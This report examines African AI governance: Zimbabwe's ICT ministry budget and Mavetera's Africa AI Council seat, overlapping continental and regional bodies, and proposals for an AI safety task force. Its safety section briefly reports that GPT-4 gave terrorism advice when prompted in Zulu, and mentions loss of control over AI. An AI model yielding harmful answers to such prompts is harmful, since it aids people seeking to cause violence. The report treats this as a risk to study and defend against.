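Mavetera has argued that the ministry can't pay for its plans. At a budget seminar in October 2026, she said it had asked for 12.72 billion Zimbabwe Gold (ZWG), the national currency, for 2027, and that the proposed allocation was ZWG1.03 billion, about 8% of the request. It would be the fourth year in a row that the ministry got less than a tenth of what it requested, according to allAfrica.

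The 8% figure overstates the problem, because ministries have good reason to bid for more than they expect to receive. The allocation is also 34.7% higher than the revised budget for 2026. But the ministry's share of national spending has fallen from 0.46% in 2021 to a proposed 0.28% in 2027, which is harder to reconcile with the government's claim that AI is central to its development plans.

The ministry has also struggled to spend its budget, and had used only 33% of the year's allocation by the end of September 2026. Mavetera blamed much of this on the Treasury, which had released only ZWG344.6 million of the ZWG763.5 million due for the year. The figures mostly support her explanation, since that release limited the ministry to spending 45% of its budget. But the ministry had also left about ZWG90 million of the released money unspent, and Mavetera accepted that its purchasing procedures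 needed to improve.

### The Agritech Blueprint

Zimbabwe "spearheaded and launched" the Agritech Blueprint under Mnangagwa, according to the ministry's statement. The blueprint sets out ways to use digital tools, including AI, to raise farm output, improve food security and help rural communities cope with climate change.

This experience is relevant to the council because Lacina Koné had named farming as one of the areas where Africa most needs useful AI. A minister who has worked on a plan for many countries should also know which parts are hard to agree on. But the account of Zimbabwe's leadership comes from its own government, and none of the January reports named a country that had adopted the blueprint, a project that had come out of it or a farmer who had benefited.

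Leading a blueprint didn't guarantee a minister's seat either, since South Africa had prompted the one on AI and got none.

### Connectivity, data protection and online rights

Independent measures of Zimbabwe's readiness are much less favorable than the ministry's. The country ranked 149th of 193 in the United Nations' 2024 index of digital government, according to *Zimbabwe Targets AI-Driven Growth Under New National Strategy* (Kassouwi, 2026). It scored zero in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, though even the best African score was low, Wanyama wrote for CIPESA, an African digital rights group. Both indexes predate the strategy and the charter. Wanyama also found that the strategy fits the AU's priorities well, which gives the ministry's claim about policy readiness some support on paper.

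Power cuts have pushed telecoms companies towards solar panels and batteries, and skilled IT workers are leaving the country, ITWeb Africa reported. Low digital literacy adds to these problems, particularly in rural areas, according to the research article *Bridging the readiness gap*. The chair of Parliament's ICT committee, Vusimuzi Moyo, complained at the October seminar about poor rural connections, badly maintained equipment and late government projects.

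Mavetera replied with a list of results for 2026. The ministry had connected 460 health institutions, equipped 300 schools with computer laboratories and opened 114 free internet hotspots. It had trained 9,000 people directly, and its partners had trained another 135,227. These gains depend on the connections continuing to work, and Mavetera warned that donated equipment still needs electricity, maintenance and paid internet subscriptions.

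The minister seems to share some of the critics' frustration. Earlier that month she had told POTRAZ to do more than issue licences and collect revenue, and demanded measurable improvements in the quality, price and reach of broadband (Tendai, 2026, *Govt orders Potraz to confront poor service, high costs*).

Zimbabwe's Cyber and Data Protection Act has been in force since March 2022 and covers some automated decisions, such as a bank's software refusing a loan. Regulations from 2024 require data controllers to get a licence and organisations to appoint a data protection officer. But Magaya found little publicly visible enforcement, and thinks many organisations don't know that the Act already applies to their AI systems. The government's launch of the AI strategy, four years after the Act took effect, included plans to "operationalize" the Act, according to UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils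 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*.

POTRAZ regulates telecoms and enforces the Act, and under the strategy it would also run the sandbox and house the AI regulator. Giving one body all these jobs saves money and scarce staff, but POTRAZ could invite a start-up to test a product and later have to investigate the same product for misusing personal data. Magaya suggests separate units with their own budgets, or a dedicated body for AI.

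The most serious criticism concerns online speech. In *Implications of Zim’s National AI Strategy on freedom of expression*, published in The Standard, the press freedom group MISA Zimbabwe objects to section 164C, which makes sending "false data messages" a crime and which the authorities have used against journalists. The group also objects to the Cybersecurity and Monitoring Centre, which operates under the president's office without oversight by judges.

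Under the AI strategy, the government would add a National Reality Check Platform, an AI system for verifying claims in the media and in official communications. The strategy doesn't specify who would run it or what criteria it would use. If a reporter wrote that a public hospital had run out of insulin and the health ministry denied it, a platform that relied on official data might label the report false. A prosecutor could then treat that label as evidence of a crime. MISA accepts that the strategy does not order censorship, but worries that the government could build the system before Parliament has set any limits on it.

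At the launch, Mnangagwa responded to such worries by saying that AI should be "human-centric, transparent, fair, and free from bias", and that legal controls on it would protect "national interests" as well as people's dignity. MISA had objected to this kind of language because the strategy doesn't define the national interest and officials have used similar terms to justify restricting speech. The charter's complaints process could help, but only if the people who hear complaints are independent of the ministries that use the systems. The government does not appear to have replied to MISA's points about section 164C or the monitoring centre.

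### What one seat of 15 allows

A seat gives Mavetera a say in what the council discusses and recommends. For example, she could propose a common format for photographs of diseased maize, so that a system trained in Zimbabwe would also work with pictures from Kenya and Nigeria. The council includes the ministers of both countries and executives whose companies build such systems. If the council agreed, she could use the format in her own ministry's projects straight away.

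Mavetera could not make Kenya, Nigeria or Zimbabwe's own agriculture ministry use it, and she could not spend money that the Treasury hasn't released. The other 14 members can't require Zimbabwe's government to repeal section 164C or publish the rules for its verification platform, so her appointment is weak evidence that the country's digital policies meet any particular standard.

On 24 March 2026 Smart Africa's ICT ministers also elected Mavetera to chair their own council, with Côte d'Ivoire as vice-chair, Zhakata reported. This second position may matter more. The ministers' council is separate from the Africa AI Council and includes ministers from the whole alliance. It is only consultative under the 2021 agreement, but its chair is well placed to present the AI council's advice to the governments that would have to carry it out.

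Mavetera was still ICT minister on 30 November 2026, when she spoke at a student conference on AI in Harare. There appears to be no public record of her proposing anything in the Africa AI Council since she joined it. Neither Nyandoro's report of the Harare speech nor allAfrica's account of her remarks at the October seminar mentions the council.

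## Who else writes AI policy for Africa

Zimbabwe helps shape continental AI policy through two bodies. Mavetera sits on the Africa AI Council, and in February 2026 Zimbabwe got a seat on the committee of heads of state that oversees the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, which is writing its own AI guidelines for the continent. Of the seven countries with a minister on the council, all but Rwanda belong to that committee, according to the African Union's (2026) summit decisions.

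Smart Africa set up the council to give governments a common approach to AI. Several other organisations share this aim or are writing rules for part of the continent, but only the AU has a known formal link to the council.

| Body | Members | Authority | Formal link to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 states | Can negotiate treaties, adopt common policies and instruct the AU Commission | The Commission helped to choose the members, and a commissioner sits on the Smart Africa Board |
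| AU advisory group on AI | Advisers chaired by Samson Itodo | Advises the Commission on governance, peace and security | None known |
| East African Community | Eight states | Can pass regional laws, but its AI strategy is still a draft | None known |
| West African AI framework | Six French-speaking countries | Unclear | None known |
| Africa Public Interest AI Council | Includes the Kenyan journalist John-Allan Namu | Can only advise | None known |

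### The African Union

The AU has the strongest claim to speak for Africa, since every state on the continent belongs to it and it has its own seat at the G20, the group of large economies. Its heads of state met in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February 2026, three weeks after the council's first meeting. They dealt with AI in at least four separate decisions:

- In a decision on public health, they named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health.
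- In a decision on the G20, they created a yearly AI for Africa Conference and asked the AU Commission to write a roadmap for AI and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments.
- In a decision on reforming the AU, they asked the Commission for early-warning systems that use AI and satellites.
- In a decision on AUDA-NEPAD, they asked the agency to finish its guidelines on responsible AI. They also recognised the AU's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies as a "key AU advisory mechanism".

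None of these passages mentions the Africa AI Council. That is a little surprising, because the roadmap is to cover skills, data governance and compute, which are three of the council's six fields. The AU's drafters may just prefer to name AU bodies. The Commission has to consult "Member States and partners" on the roadmap, and Smart Africa could count as a partner, but the decision doesn't oblige the Commission to ask the council for advice.

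The council might have become the AI advisory board that the AU planned in its strategy. The February decisions make this less likely, since the AU already had a panel advising on AI, genomics and nanotechnology, and by April it had a second group working only on AI.

This second group advises on AI in governance, peace and security. Its chair, Samson Itodo, briefed the AU's Peace and Security Council on 16 April, at a meeting of ministers from its 15 member states. In its *Communiqué* (2026), the Peace and Security Council asks the Commission to speed up work on a common African position on AI and to report regularly on new risks, with the group's help. It also asks for an African fund for AI, a possible continental centre of excellence, and a network of national AI centres that would help Africa speak with one voice. The last of these aims is close to the purpose of Smart Africa's Africa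 AI Council, but the communiqué does not mention Smart Africa or its council.

In April 2025, the AU signed the Kigali declaration, which included a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa's AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025). A year later, the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite" a fund for AI infrastructure and start-ups, but didn't mention the declaration. This fund overlaps with the earlier one and may be the same fund under a different name. If they are separate, African governments will have to ask the same development banks for money twice.

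The AU's own AI policy isn't fully consistent either. On 17 February, two days after the summit, the Commission signed an agreement with Google to advance AI and digital services across the continent (African Union, 2026). In April the Peace and Security Council called for African control over the whole AI ecosystem and for industrial policies that support local data storage, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. Google might agree to store data locally for some customers, but it would almost certainly resist disclosing its source code.

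Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner who signed the Google agreement, holds the post that comes with a seat on Smart Africa's Board, which makes Mataboge the most obvious link between the council and the AU. The seat gives the AU information about the council and some influence over it, but doesn't give the council a way to put its advice before the AU's heads of state.

Even governments with a minister on the council take AI proposals elsewhere. At the April meeting, Algeria's minister for the knowledge economy, Noureddine Ouadah, called for an integrated continental framework for AI governance, according to Algeria Press Service's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026). Algeria's member of the Africa AI Council is its telecommunications minister, Sid Ali Zerrouki. This division is normal in a large government, but Algeria's work in the two organisations depends on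 the two ministries keeping each other informed.

The AU's greater authority has not brought it more money for AI. Its member states fund only 24% of its programme budget, although they set a target of 75% in 2015. The AU's AI projects are therefore likely to depend on donors and companies, as Smart Africa's do.

The AU's strategy also has critics who think it lacks practical detail. At the African School on Internet Governance in Accra, which ended on 1 November 2026, regulators, judges, campaigners and company staff spent five days assessing it in a role-playing exercise. *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*, a participant's account published by the Association for Progressive Communications, praises the strategy's commitment to human rights but finds few mechanisms to make its promises binding, funded or enforceable. The participant argues that Africa already has enough principles but "lacks checkpoints,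 registers, budgets and redress". The role-play was not a formal evaluation, but the strategy does lack a budget.

### Regional rules

The East African Community (EAC) has eight members: Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. Whitehead (2026) reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that EAC ministers had a draft regional AI strategy to consider by 17 November 2026.

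The EAC has more legal power than Smart Africa. Its regional assembly can pass laws if the heads of state approve them, and under the EAC treaty those laws take precedence over national ones in the areas the treaty covers. The draft strategy wouldn't bind anyone by itself, but the EAC could later turn parts of it into binding rules, for example on moving medical data between Kenya and Rwanda, where the council could only make recommendations.

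Kenya and Rwanda both have ministers on the council, so they could try to keep its policies compatible with those of the East African Community (EAC). The EAC also includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, two of the three AU members that did not sign the Kigali declaration. They may find a regional strategy easier to accept than the declaration.

Niyel, an advocacy organisation based in Dakar, led a similar effort in West Africa. On 6 July 2026 it announced a shared AI governance framework for six French-speaking countries, according to *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026). The framework covers most of the region's French-speaking states, which number eight, or nine if Mauritania is counted. Togo, the only one of these states with a minister on the council, may be one of the six.

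It is less clear what the countries have agreed to do. An advocacy group can bring officials together and draft a good text, but it can't commit a government to following that text. The framework's authority depends on who adopted it for each country. A cabinet decision would oblige ministries to act, while support from a few officials might end when they change jobs.

Both projects show that neighbouring countries don't need to wait for a continental agreement, but they also create more texts to reconcile. The AU works with eight regional economic communities, and many countries belong to more than one. Kenya, for example, belongs to the EAC and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, and chaired both in 2026. If both blocs wrote AI rules, Kenya would have to follow or reconcile them, along with the AU's strategy and any advice from the council.

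### A council for the public interest

The Africa Public Interest AI Council became public in October 2026. Its name is similar to that of Smart Africa's council, and both are advisory bodies, but they focus on different issues. According to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, the newer council will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and the risks AI poses to democracy. It appears to be connected to the Samawati Collective.

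The new body's choice of topics suggests why its founders wanted it to be separate from Smart Africa's council. None of that council's six working groups focuses on elections or public participation. Whitehead linked the new body's launch to Kenya's 2027 election. Kenya's minister is one of seven ministers on Smart Africa's council, which would find it awkward to criticise how a member's government used AI during a campaign. The new body, which includes an investigative journalist, can do so more easily.

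Because the public interest council is independent of governments, it has to persuade officials through reports, meetings and press coverage, whereas officials on Smart Africa's council can carry out a recommendation in their own ministries. The public interest council may still have more influence on some questions, because it can publish evidence that ministers would prefer to discuss in private.

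In June 2026, a research consortium of African and European organisations also began a four-year project to bring African perspectives into global AI rules, according to Whitehead's (2026) *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*. The project could supply evidence to either council, though neither is obliged to use it.

### How long an African treaty takes

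A binding treaty would settle many of these overlaps, since every state that ratified it would have the same obligations. The AU has a close precedent in the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and data protection. Heads of state adopted it on 27 June 2014. It needed 15 ratifications and came into force on 8 June 2023, just under nine years later.

The 15 states that brought the treaty into force were only 27% of the AU's members. Rwanda and Togo were among them, but the other five countries with a minister on the council were not, and neither were Egypt and South Africa. The treaty took effect without any of the continent's four largest technology economies, though a few more states may have ratified it since.

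ChatGPT came out while the convention still needed its last ratifications. Some of the text is still relevant, such as its protection for people against important decisions based only on automated processing of their data. But nobody drafting it could have planned for chatbots, realistic fake videos or AI agents. A treaty written in 2027 would have the same problem with technologies developed after it.

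At the Malabo Convention's pace, an AI treaty adopted at the AU's next summit, on 30 and 31 January 2027, would enter into force around the start of 2036. That pace wasn't unusually slow. The African Road Safety Charter, which the AU adopted in January 2016, got its fifteenth ratification only in February 2026.

African governments can bring a treaty into force faster when they want to. They signed the African Continental Free Trade Area agreement in March 2018, and it took effect in May 2019 after 22 ratifications. An AI treaty would probably take longer, though perhaps not nine years, because treaties on data or AI mostly bring governments new duties rather than the prospect of new trade.

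Experience with data protection offers some support for a lighter approach. At least 40 African states have a data protection law or authority, far more than the 15 whose ratifications brought the Malabo Convention into force. Governments evidently copied one another, or followed European law, without waiting for a treaty. The drawback is that the laws differ from country to country.

### Do the bodies duplicate one another?

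Solomon Ayele Dersso and Previne Habu of Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa that follows the AU, think the number of AI projects has become a problem. In *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), they warn of "policy fragmentation within the AU system" and call for one framework that all AU institutions would follow. They want to build it on existing law, including human rights treaties and the Malabo Convention.

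This argument concerns the AU's own institutions, but it applies even more strongly when Smart Africa and the regional blocs are included. South Sudan belongs to the AU, Smart Africa and the EAC, and has no known AI strategy. Suppose its ICT ministry has three people who understand AI. In one year they might have to comment on the AU's roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD's guidelines, the EAC's draft strategy and a proposal from one of the council's working groups, which would leave them little time to write rules for South Sudan.

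Duplication also weakens Africa in negotiations. A company that dislikes the AU's position on local data storage can cite a less strict text from another African body, and a donor can pick the organisation whose priorities are closest to its own. Smart Africa added another group when it launched the AI Leaders Collective, as Africapreneurs reported.

The opposing view is that a small advisory body can best connect this work. The council needs no ratifications and has no law of its own to defend. Its ministers already belong to other organisations, so Kabogo could bring the EAC's draft to the governance group and take the group's comments back to Nairobi. The council could also publish a table showing where the AU, EAC and West African texts agree, which would save small ministries weeks of reading.

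The Kigali declaration fits this view. Its signatories endorsed the council and also promised national policies that align with the AU's strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*. On paper, the council adds to the AU's work, and the signatories presumably expected the council and the strategy to support each other.

So far there is more evidence of duplication than of coordination. The AU's 2026 decisions and the April communiqué leave the council out, and there is no public sign that the council has commented on the EAC's draft or the West African framework. But the reply to Dersso and Habu is about what a light body could do, and the council is barely a year old. It could start with little effort by agreeing with the AU Commission on who drafts what.

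The AU's negotiations over the division of labour between itself, the regional blocs and member states are a good opportunity to define the council's role. Its heads of state want to adopt the result in January 2027. The February decision on that framework doesn't mention Smart Africa, but the AU could settle the council's role in a separate agreement. One line giving the council a right to comment on continental AI texts would help more than another declaration of shared aims.

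Some overlap is useful, however. Merging the public interest council into Smart Africa's would save some money, but it would also remove a critic. Regional blocs can try different rules and learn from the results. Overlap is most wasteful when two bodies do the same technical job, such as writing guidelines on how ministries should buy AI systems, because the same few experts have to do the work twice.

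### The case for national watchdogs

Sandra Tombe and Naomi Kilungu (2026) argue that continental and global bodies can't protect people without strong national institutions. They recommend independent national bodies to investigate harm from AI. The Stimson Center in Washington published their policy brief, *Priorities for Africa*, in April, but the views in it are their own and not the centre's.

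Their main reason is that the government itself may cause the harm. During Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024, networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures, some implying that Russia was behind the protests. The government also ordered an internet shutdown. In 2025, a former Ethiopian state minister posted an AI-generated video urging Ethiopia to take Eritrea's port of Assab.

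The shutdown is the strongest evidence of state abuse, although it did not involve AI. Coordinated accounts are hard to trace to whoever paid for them, and a video from a former official doesn't prove that the government approved it. Still, these examples show why an AI unit inside a ministry may be a poor judge of the government's conduct. They are also awkward for the AU, whose champion for AI leads the Ethiopian government.

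The AU's strategy already calls for independent oversight institutions, but Tombe and Kilungu found none in operation. Kenya has an AI task force, Mauritius a working group, and Egypt and Zambia national councils, but these are all government bodies with limited oversight powers. Tombe and Kilungu counted 13 African countries with an AI strategy and another 14 that were writing one. Many governments could therefore still add an independent oversight body to their plans.

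A new institution costs money, and Tombe and Kilungu accept that some states may prefer to give an existing body more independence. A human rights commission or data protection authority would be a sensible choice if it had its own budget and a director whom ministers couldn't easily dismiss. It would also need staff who can test an AI system, and such people are scarce in most countries.

This argument is a reason to expect only limited help from the Africa AI Council. When a faulty government system cuts off a person's welfare payments, that person needs someone nearby who can obtain the records and order a correction. The council can't do either. It could recommend a common model for national watchdogs and help them share technical staff, but its seven ministers would then be proposing tighter control over their own governments.

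### Africa in world forums

African governments often call for a common voice because they want more influence on rules made elsewhere. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Every UN member could take part, so African countries could attend without a council, but they would have needed one, or the AU, to prepare a shared position beforehand.

The AU's common position on AI was still unfinished when the Peace and Security Council met that April. There is no public sign that the Africa AI Council prepared a text for the dialogue or spoke there. Niyel announced the framework for the six West African countries at the dialogue, so a national or regional group could find an audience in Geneva without the council's help.

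Africa has eight of the 40 seats on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Tombe and Kilungu. That is 20%, slightly more than its share of the world's population. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the eight don't vote as a bloc or take instructions from African governments. The council has no seat on the panel, and there is no evidence that it helped select its members.

Africa's position is weaker in some older forums. Tombe and Kilungu note that 17 African countries and the European Union attended UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2024, but that the AU did not. The AU could have spoken for the African states that have not joined the underlying convention, about half of the total.

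The AI for Good Global Commission is the forum closest to Smart Africa. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in July that Africans held eight seats and that Paul Kagame would co-chair it. Kagame also chairs the Smart Africa Board, and the ITU's secretary-general sits on it. AI for Good is the ITU's programme on useful applications of AI.

Kagame could therefore take the council's advice directly to the commission. But nobody seems to have reported that the council nominated him or any of the other Africans, and his seat does not make the council a member. The next UN dialogue is due in New York in 2027. African delegations could bring a shared text if the AU finishes its common position in time. The council could still contribute to that position if the AU Commission asks.

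## AI safety and security in the council's remit

Smart Africa has not assigned AI safety or AI security to any of the council's six working groups. The governance group is the most likely to deal with them, because it covers regulation, standards and ethics. But Smart Africa did not mention safety when it described the group's work in the call for nominations, so the group's members can decide whether to spend time on it.

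AI safety and AI security overlap. Safety usually means preventing AI systems from causing harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or, in the most serious case, escaping human control. Security means protecting AI systems from attack and keeping criminals, terrorists or hostile states from using them as weapons.

Smart Africa has published little about the council's role in AI safety or security. In its February 2025 launch statement, carried by TechAfrica News (2025), it presented the council as a way to speed up growth and prepare workers for AI-driven industries. Lacina Koné compared AI to an "African arrow" that could bring prosperity if thrown with "the right ethical frameworks and inclusive policies". In the November release in allAfrica, Smart Africa promised that AI would be "responsibly deployed" but did not mention safety, security or risk.

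*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found little about safety in the declaration that governments signed in Kigali in April 2025. According to the paper, the AU went further in its Continental AI Strategy, where it asked governments to regulate the safety and security of advanced systems. The AU also called for the expert group on peace and security that Samson Itodo chairs.

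### The proposal for a task force

A month after the Steering Committee approved the council, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) asked it to take up AI safety and security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published their brief, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, on 7 May. They expected the council to concentrate on innovation and probably avoid heavy regulation. The council had no members yet, so there was still time to influence its plans.

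One proposal was for the council to start by convening a temporary working group of African safety experts. The group would develop a common African position on AI's risks, advise the council and represent it in international forums. The council would host the group but leave it free to work with other organisations across the continent.

The group would also help the council establish a permanent regional task force. The task force's experts would check that AI models used in Africa meet safety standards, study how risks appear in particular countries and help governments set up their own safety units. Once those units were working well, the task force would become mainly a forum for exchanging methods. Wiaterek and colleagues suggested building on existing research centres, such as Action Lab Africa, the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute. They left the council to choose a host and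 decide how independent the task force should be.

The plan is ambitious for a council that can only give advice. A task force under it could test any model on the market and publish the results, but it couldn't force a company to fix a fault or hand over an unreleased model. Google and Microsoft executives sit on the council, so the testers would also need protection from pressure by the council itself.

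### The evidence that Africa is more exposed

Wiaterek and colleagues first claim that advanced AI could do great harm anywhere, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The report, whose advisers included representatives of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya, reviews research on risks such as biological attacks, manipulation of public opinion and loss of control over AI systems. It found no technique that fully resolves even the existing harms from AI.

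Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, made a similar point in a July 2026 interview republished by allAfrica (2026). He said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for governments to prepare for a catastrophe, though it doesn't show how likely one is.

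Wiaterek and colleagues also expect the harm to affect Africa more, and Tombe and Kilungu agree. The clearest evidence is that models make more false claims in African languages than in English, and that users can more easily trick them into giving dangerous answers in those languages. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, gave advice on committing terrorism in response to a prompt in Zulu, which millions of South Africans speak. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, so its current models may not have this weakness. But the case shows how a company can test a model thoroughly in English and miss a fault in another language.

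The evidence on political manipulation is weaker. Wiaterek and colleagues mention AI-generated avatars that spread disinformation in Burkina Faso. Segun and colleagues add a case from Ghana's presidential election, in which OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its social media posts. Both cases show that people in Africa use AI for political manipulation, but neither shows that it changed votes or that Africa suffers more from it than other regions. Some of the paper's other examples, such as attacks on health workers during the Congolese Ebola outbreaks of 2018 to 2020, predate ChatGPT.

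The case that Africa is exposed to job losses is better. Several English-speaking African countries have built industries that handle customer service and office work for foreign companies. Kenya's trade association for the sector counts almost two million digital workers, and the industry contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy, according to Segun and colleagues. AI threatens entry-level work most, and India and sub-Saharan Africa are due to supply about two-thirds of the world's new workers in the coming years. African governments also have less money than rich ones to retrain people or support them while they look for work. A safety task force could do little about this because the jobs depend on what foreign companies choose to buy.

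The last part of the argument is that African governments can't prepare quickly enough alone. The Global Index on Responsible AI found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Kenya was the only one with a government policy framework, concrete government activities and work by organisations outside government. The researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, so the figures are old. They planned a second edition for July 2026, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026*.

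Wiaterek and colleagues argued in a brief that a regional task force could act sooner than national governments, whose plans often take a year or two. But the council still hasn't announced a task force, and a government that started a 12-month plan when the brief came out could have finished it by May 2026.

### The view that access and investment come first

Koné has said that not investing in AI would bring "a definite economic setback" and growing technological dependence on the United States and China. On this view, the main danger for Africa is having too little AI. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said in the same allAfrica article that many developing countries share this worry. They fear that AI is advancing so fast that they may never catch up if they fall behind now.

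If that's right, the order matters, because a country can write safety rules later but may not be able to recover lost years of growth. Supporters of this view can also argue that safety work itself requires skills and computing power. Segun and colleagues concede that the shortage of compute makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests on the most advanced models.

Wiaterek and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could contribute $2.9 trillion to the African economy by 2030, and they want investment to pay for safety as well as adoption. Safety and adoption compete for scarce specialists, but much safety work consists of checking that a product does what the seller promised, which also protects a government's investment.

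Preparing for rare catastrophes is harder to justify to a finance minister, because the benefit is invisible if nothing happens and African governments have little influence over the companies that build the most powerful models. These difficulties are an argument for sharing the cost through one regional team, as Wiaterek and colleagues proposed.

Putting development first doesn't always mean buying more AI. Chinasa Okolo, one of the brief's three authors, has since said that building hospitals, paying teachers and providing reliable electricity would often solve problems better than an AI system. While working with the World Bank, Okolo found suppliers pressing African governments to buy AI products, many of which Okolo thought unnecessary. In Whitehead's *UN AI Panel Member* (2026), a member of the UN's scientific panel advised governments to identify their communities' problems before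 deciding what data and technology to acquire.

### What safety meant at the Delhi roundtable

Okolo made those remarks in Delhi on 20 February 2026, at a roundtable on what safe AI means for Africa. AI Safety South Africa, a research and training group, helped run it, apparently with the ILINA Program. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) shows that the speakers used "safety" much more broadly than most AI companies do.

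Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, objected to AI systems that make Africans dependent instead of building their abilities. Thigo called it "digital neocolonialism" when companies extract African data while the profits go abroad, and called systems built without African knowledge and cultures "an existential threat".

Researchers usually reserve the term "existential risk" for events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Thigo wanted to redefine it for Africa around threats to democracy and social harmony, and dismissed the chance of "an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa". Thigo added that a few scientists should still study models that go rogue, but that governments should put more effort into the harms they are likely to face.

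Thigo is probably right that ministers will pay more attention to election disinformation than to human extinction, but a catastrophe that began elsewhere could still harm Africa. An engineered virus could arrive by plane, and an attack on widely used banking software could stop mobile payments in Nairobi. The broad definition also makes it harder to set priorities, because a ministry can't treat cultural bias, foreign ownership and a pandemic as equally urgent.

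Jonathan Shock, who directs the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, took a position between the two. Shock called loss of control over AI extremely important to study, but was more worried in the short term about disinformation, which often targets female politicians. One person can now build an AI agent to run a whole disinformation campaign. Shock didn't expect compulsory watermarks on AI-generated media to help for long, because a malicious user could choose an open model that doesn't add them.

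Okolo wanted better records of the harm AI does in Africa. Okolo said that searching for "Africa" in existing databases of AI incidents tends to return results about African Americans, and that disputes over automated exam grading in Nigeria and South Africa got little attention. Without better records, neither side of the debate over priorities can easily show how much harm AI is already doing there.

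Thigo made the most practical suggestion, which was for governments to write safety benchmarks and audits into their contracts for AI systems. A company is most willing to accept such terms before the sale, when it still wants the business. These clauses wouldn't require a new law or institute, and they would give testers some of the power that a task force under the council would lack. They would work best if many governments asked for the same ones, and the council is well placed to recommend them.

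### Institutes, research groups and the international network

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main international network for testing advanced AI. It joined nine other members in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, when the network published its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Thigo represented Kenya, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The members planned to work on AI-generated content, tests of large models and a shared scientific approach to assessing risks.

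Six months later, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote of "Africa's exclusion" from the network's discussions, overlooking Kenya's membership. Their worry still applies to the rest of the continent, since one national seat doesn't guarantee that other African governments see what Kenya learns. Segun and colleagues report that Kenya joined as the only member without a dedicated safety institute. According to the OECD, Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 calls for "AI risk and safety mechanisms".

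In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the UK government announced. Kenya remained a member, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The members later met in Seoul to continue work on a guide to good testing practice, available through AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. African governments outside the network can use the guide if they have staff who can run the tests.

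In August 2025 Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa. Eswatini has since come closest to having one. allAfrica (2026) reported that the country's standards authority and AICE Africa, an AI governance organisation, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. The partners plan a laboratory that would test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure.

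The laboratory is still a proposal, and the centre will begin by modernising the standards authority's operations. It can't certify AI products until it has accreditation, qualified staff and proven test methods. The partners plan to train auditors and regulators and host a regional safety summit in July 2027.

Other governments have created or announced more general AI bodies. Rwanda approved a National AI Agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026). Nigeria's minister, Bosun Tijani, presented a vision for a National AI Trust that month (Whitehead, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*, 2026). Namibia opened a National AI Institute in September (Whitehead, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*, 2026). None of the three appears to have safety testing as its main purpose, though any could take it on.

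Most of the existing expertise is in universities and non-profit groups. The University of Cape Town offers African governments quick research and technical help at international safety forums, according to its *Policy & Governance Work*. On the day of the Delhi roundtable, the university also announced the African Compute Initiative, which will let researchers at other African universities use its computers. The Global Center on AI Governance has a programme on AI safety and security and, in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, asked for region-by-region evidence on safety and testing.

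Testing will need people as well as computers. Segun and colleagues want tests in at least 25 African languages. If the test in each language had 1,000 questions and a fluent speaker needed two minutes to judge each answer, testing one model would take more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. The testers would have to repeat much of this for every major new model, so it would help if several institutions shared the work.

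### Whether the council has acted

There is no public sign that the council has convened the safety working group or recommended the task force. The continental AI safety institute that Segun and colleagues proposed in August 2025 does not seem to exist either. The council's planners may well have known about both ideas, because one of Segun's co-authors worked at Qhala, the company helping to design the council. Wiaterek and Abungu were also co-authors.

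In Delhi, Okolo described the council as a complement to the UN's scientific panel and separately called on governments to set up safety institutes. Members may have discussed safety in private. The governance group could use one of the AI Leaders Collective's short projects to draft the contract clauses Thigo suggested, without waiting for a task force.
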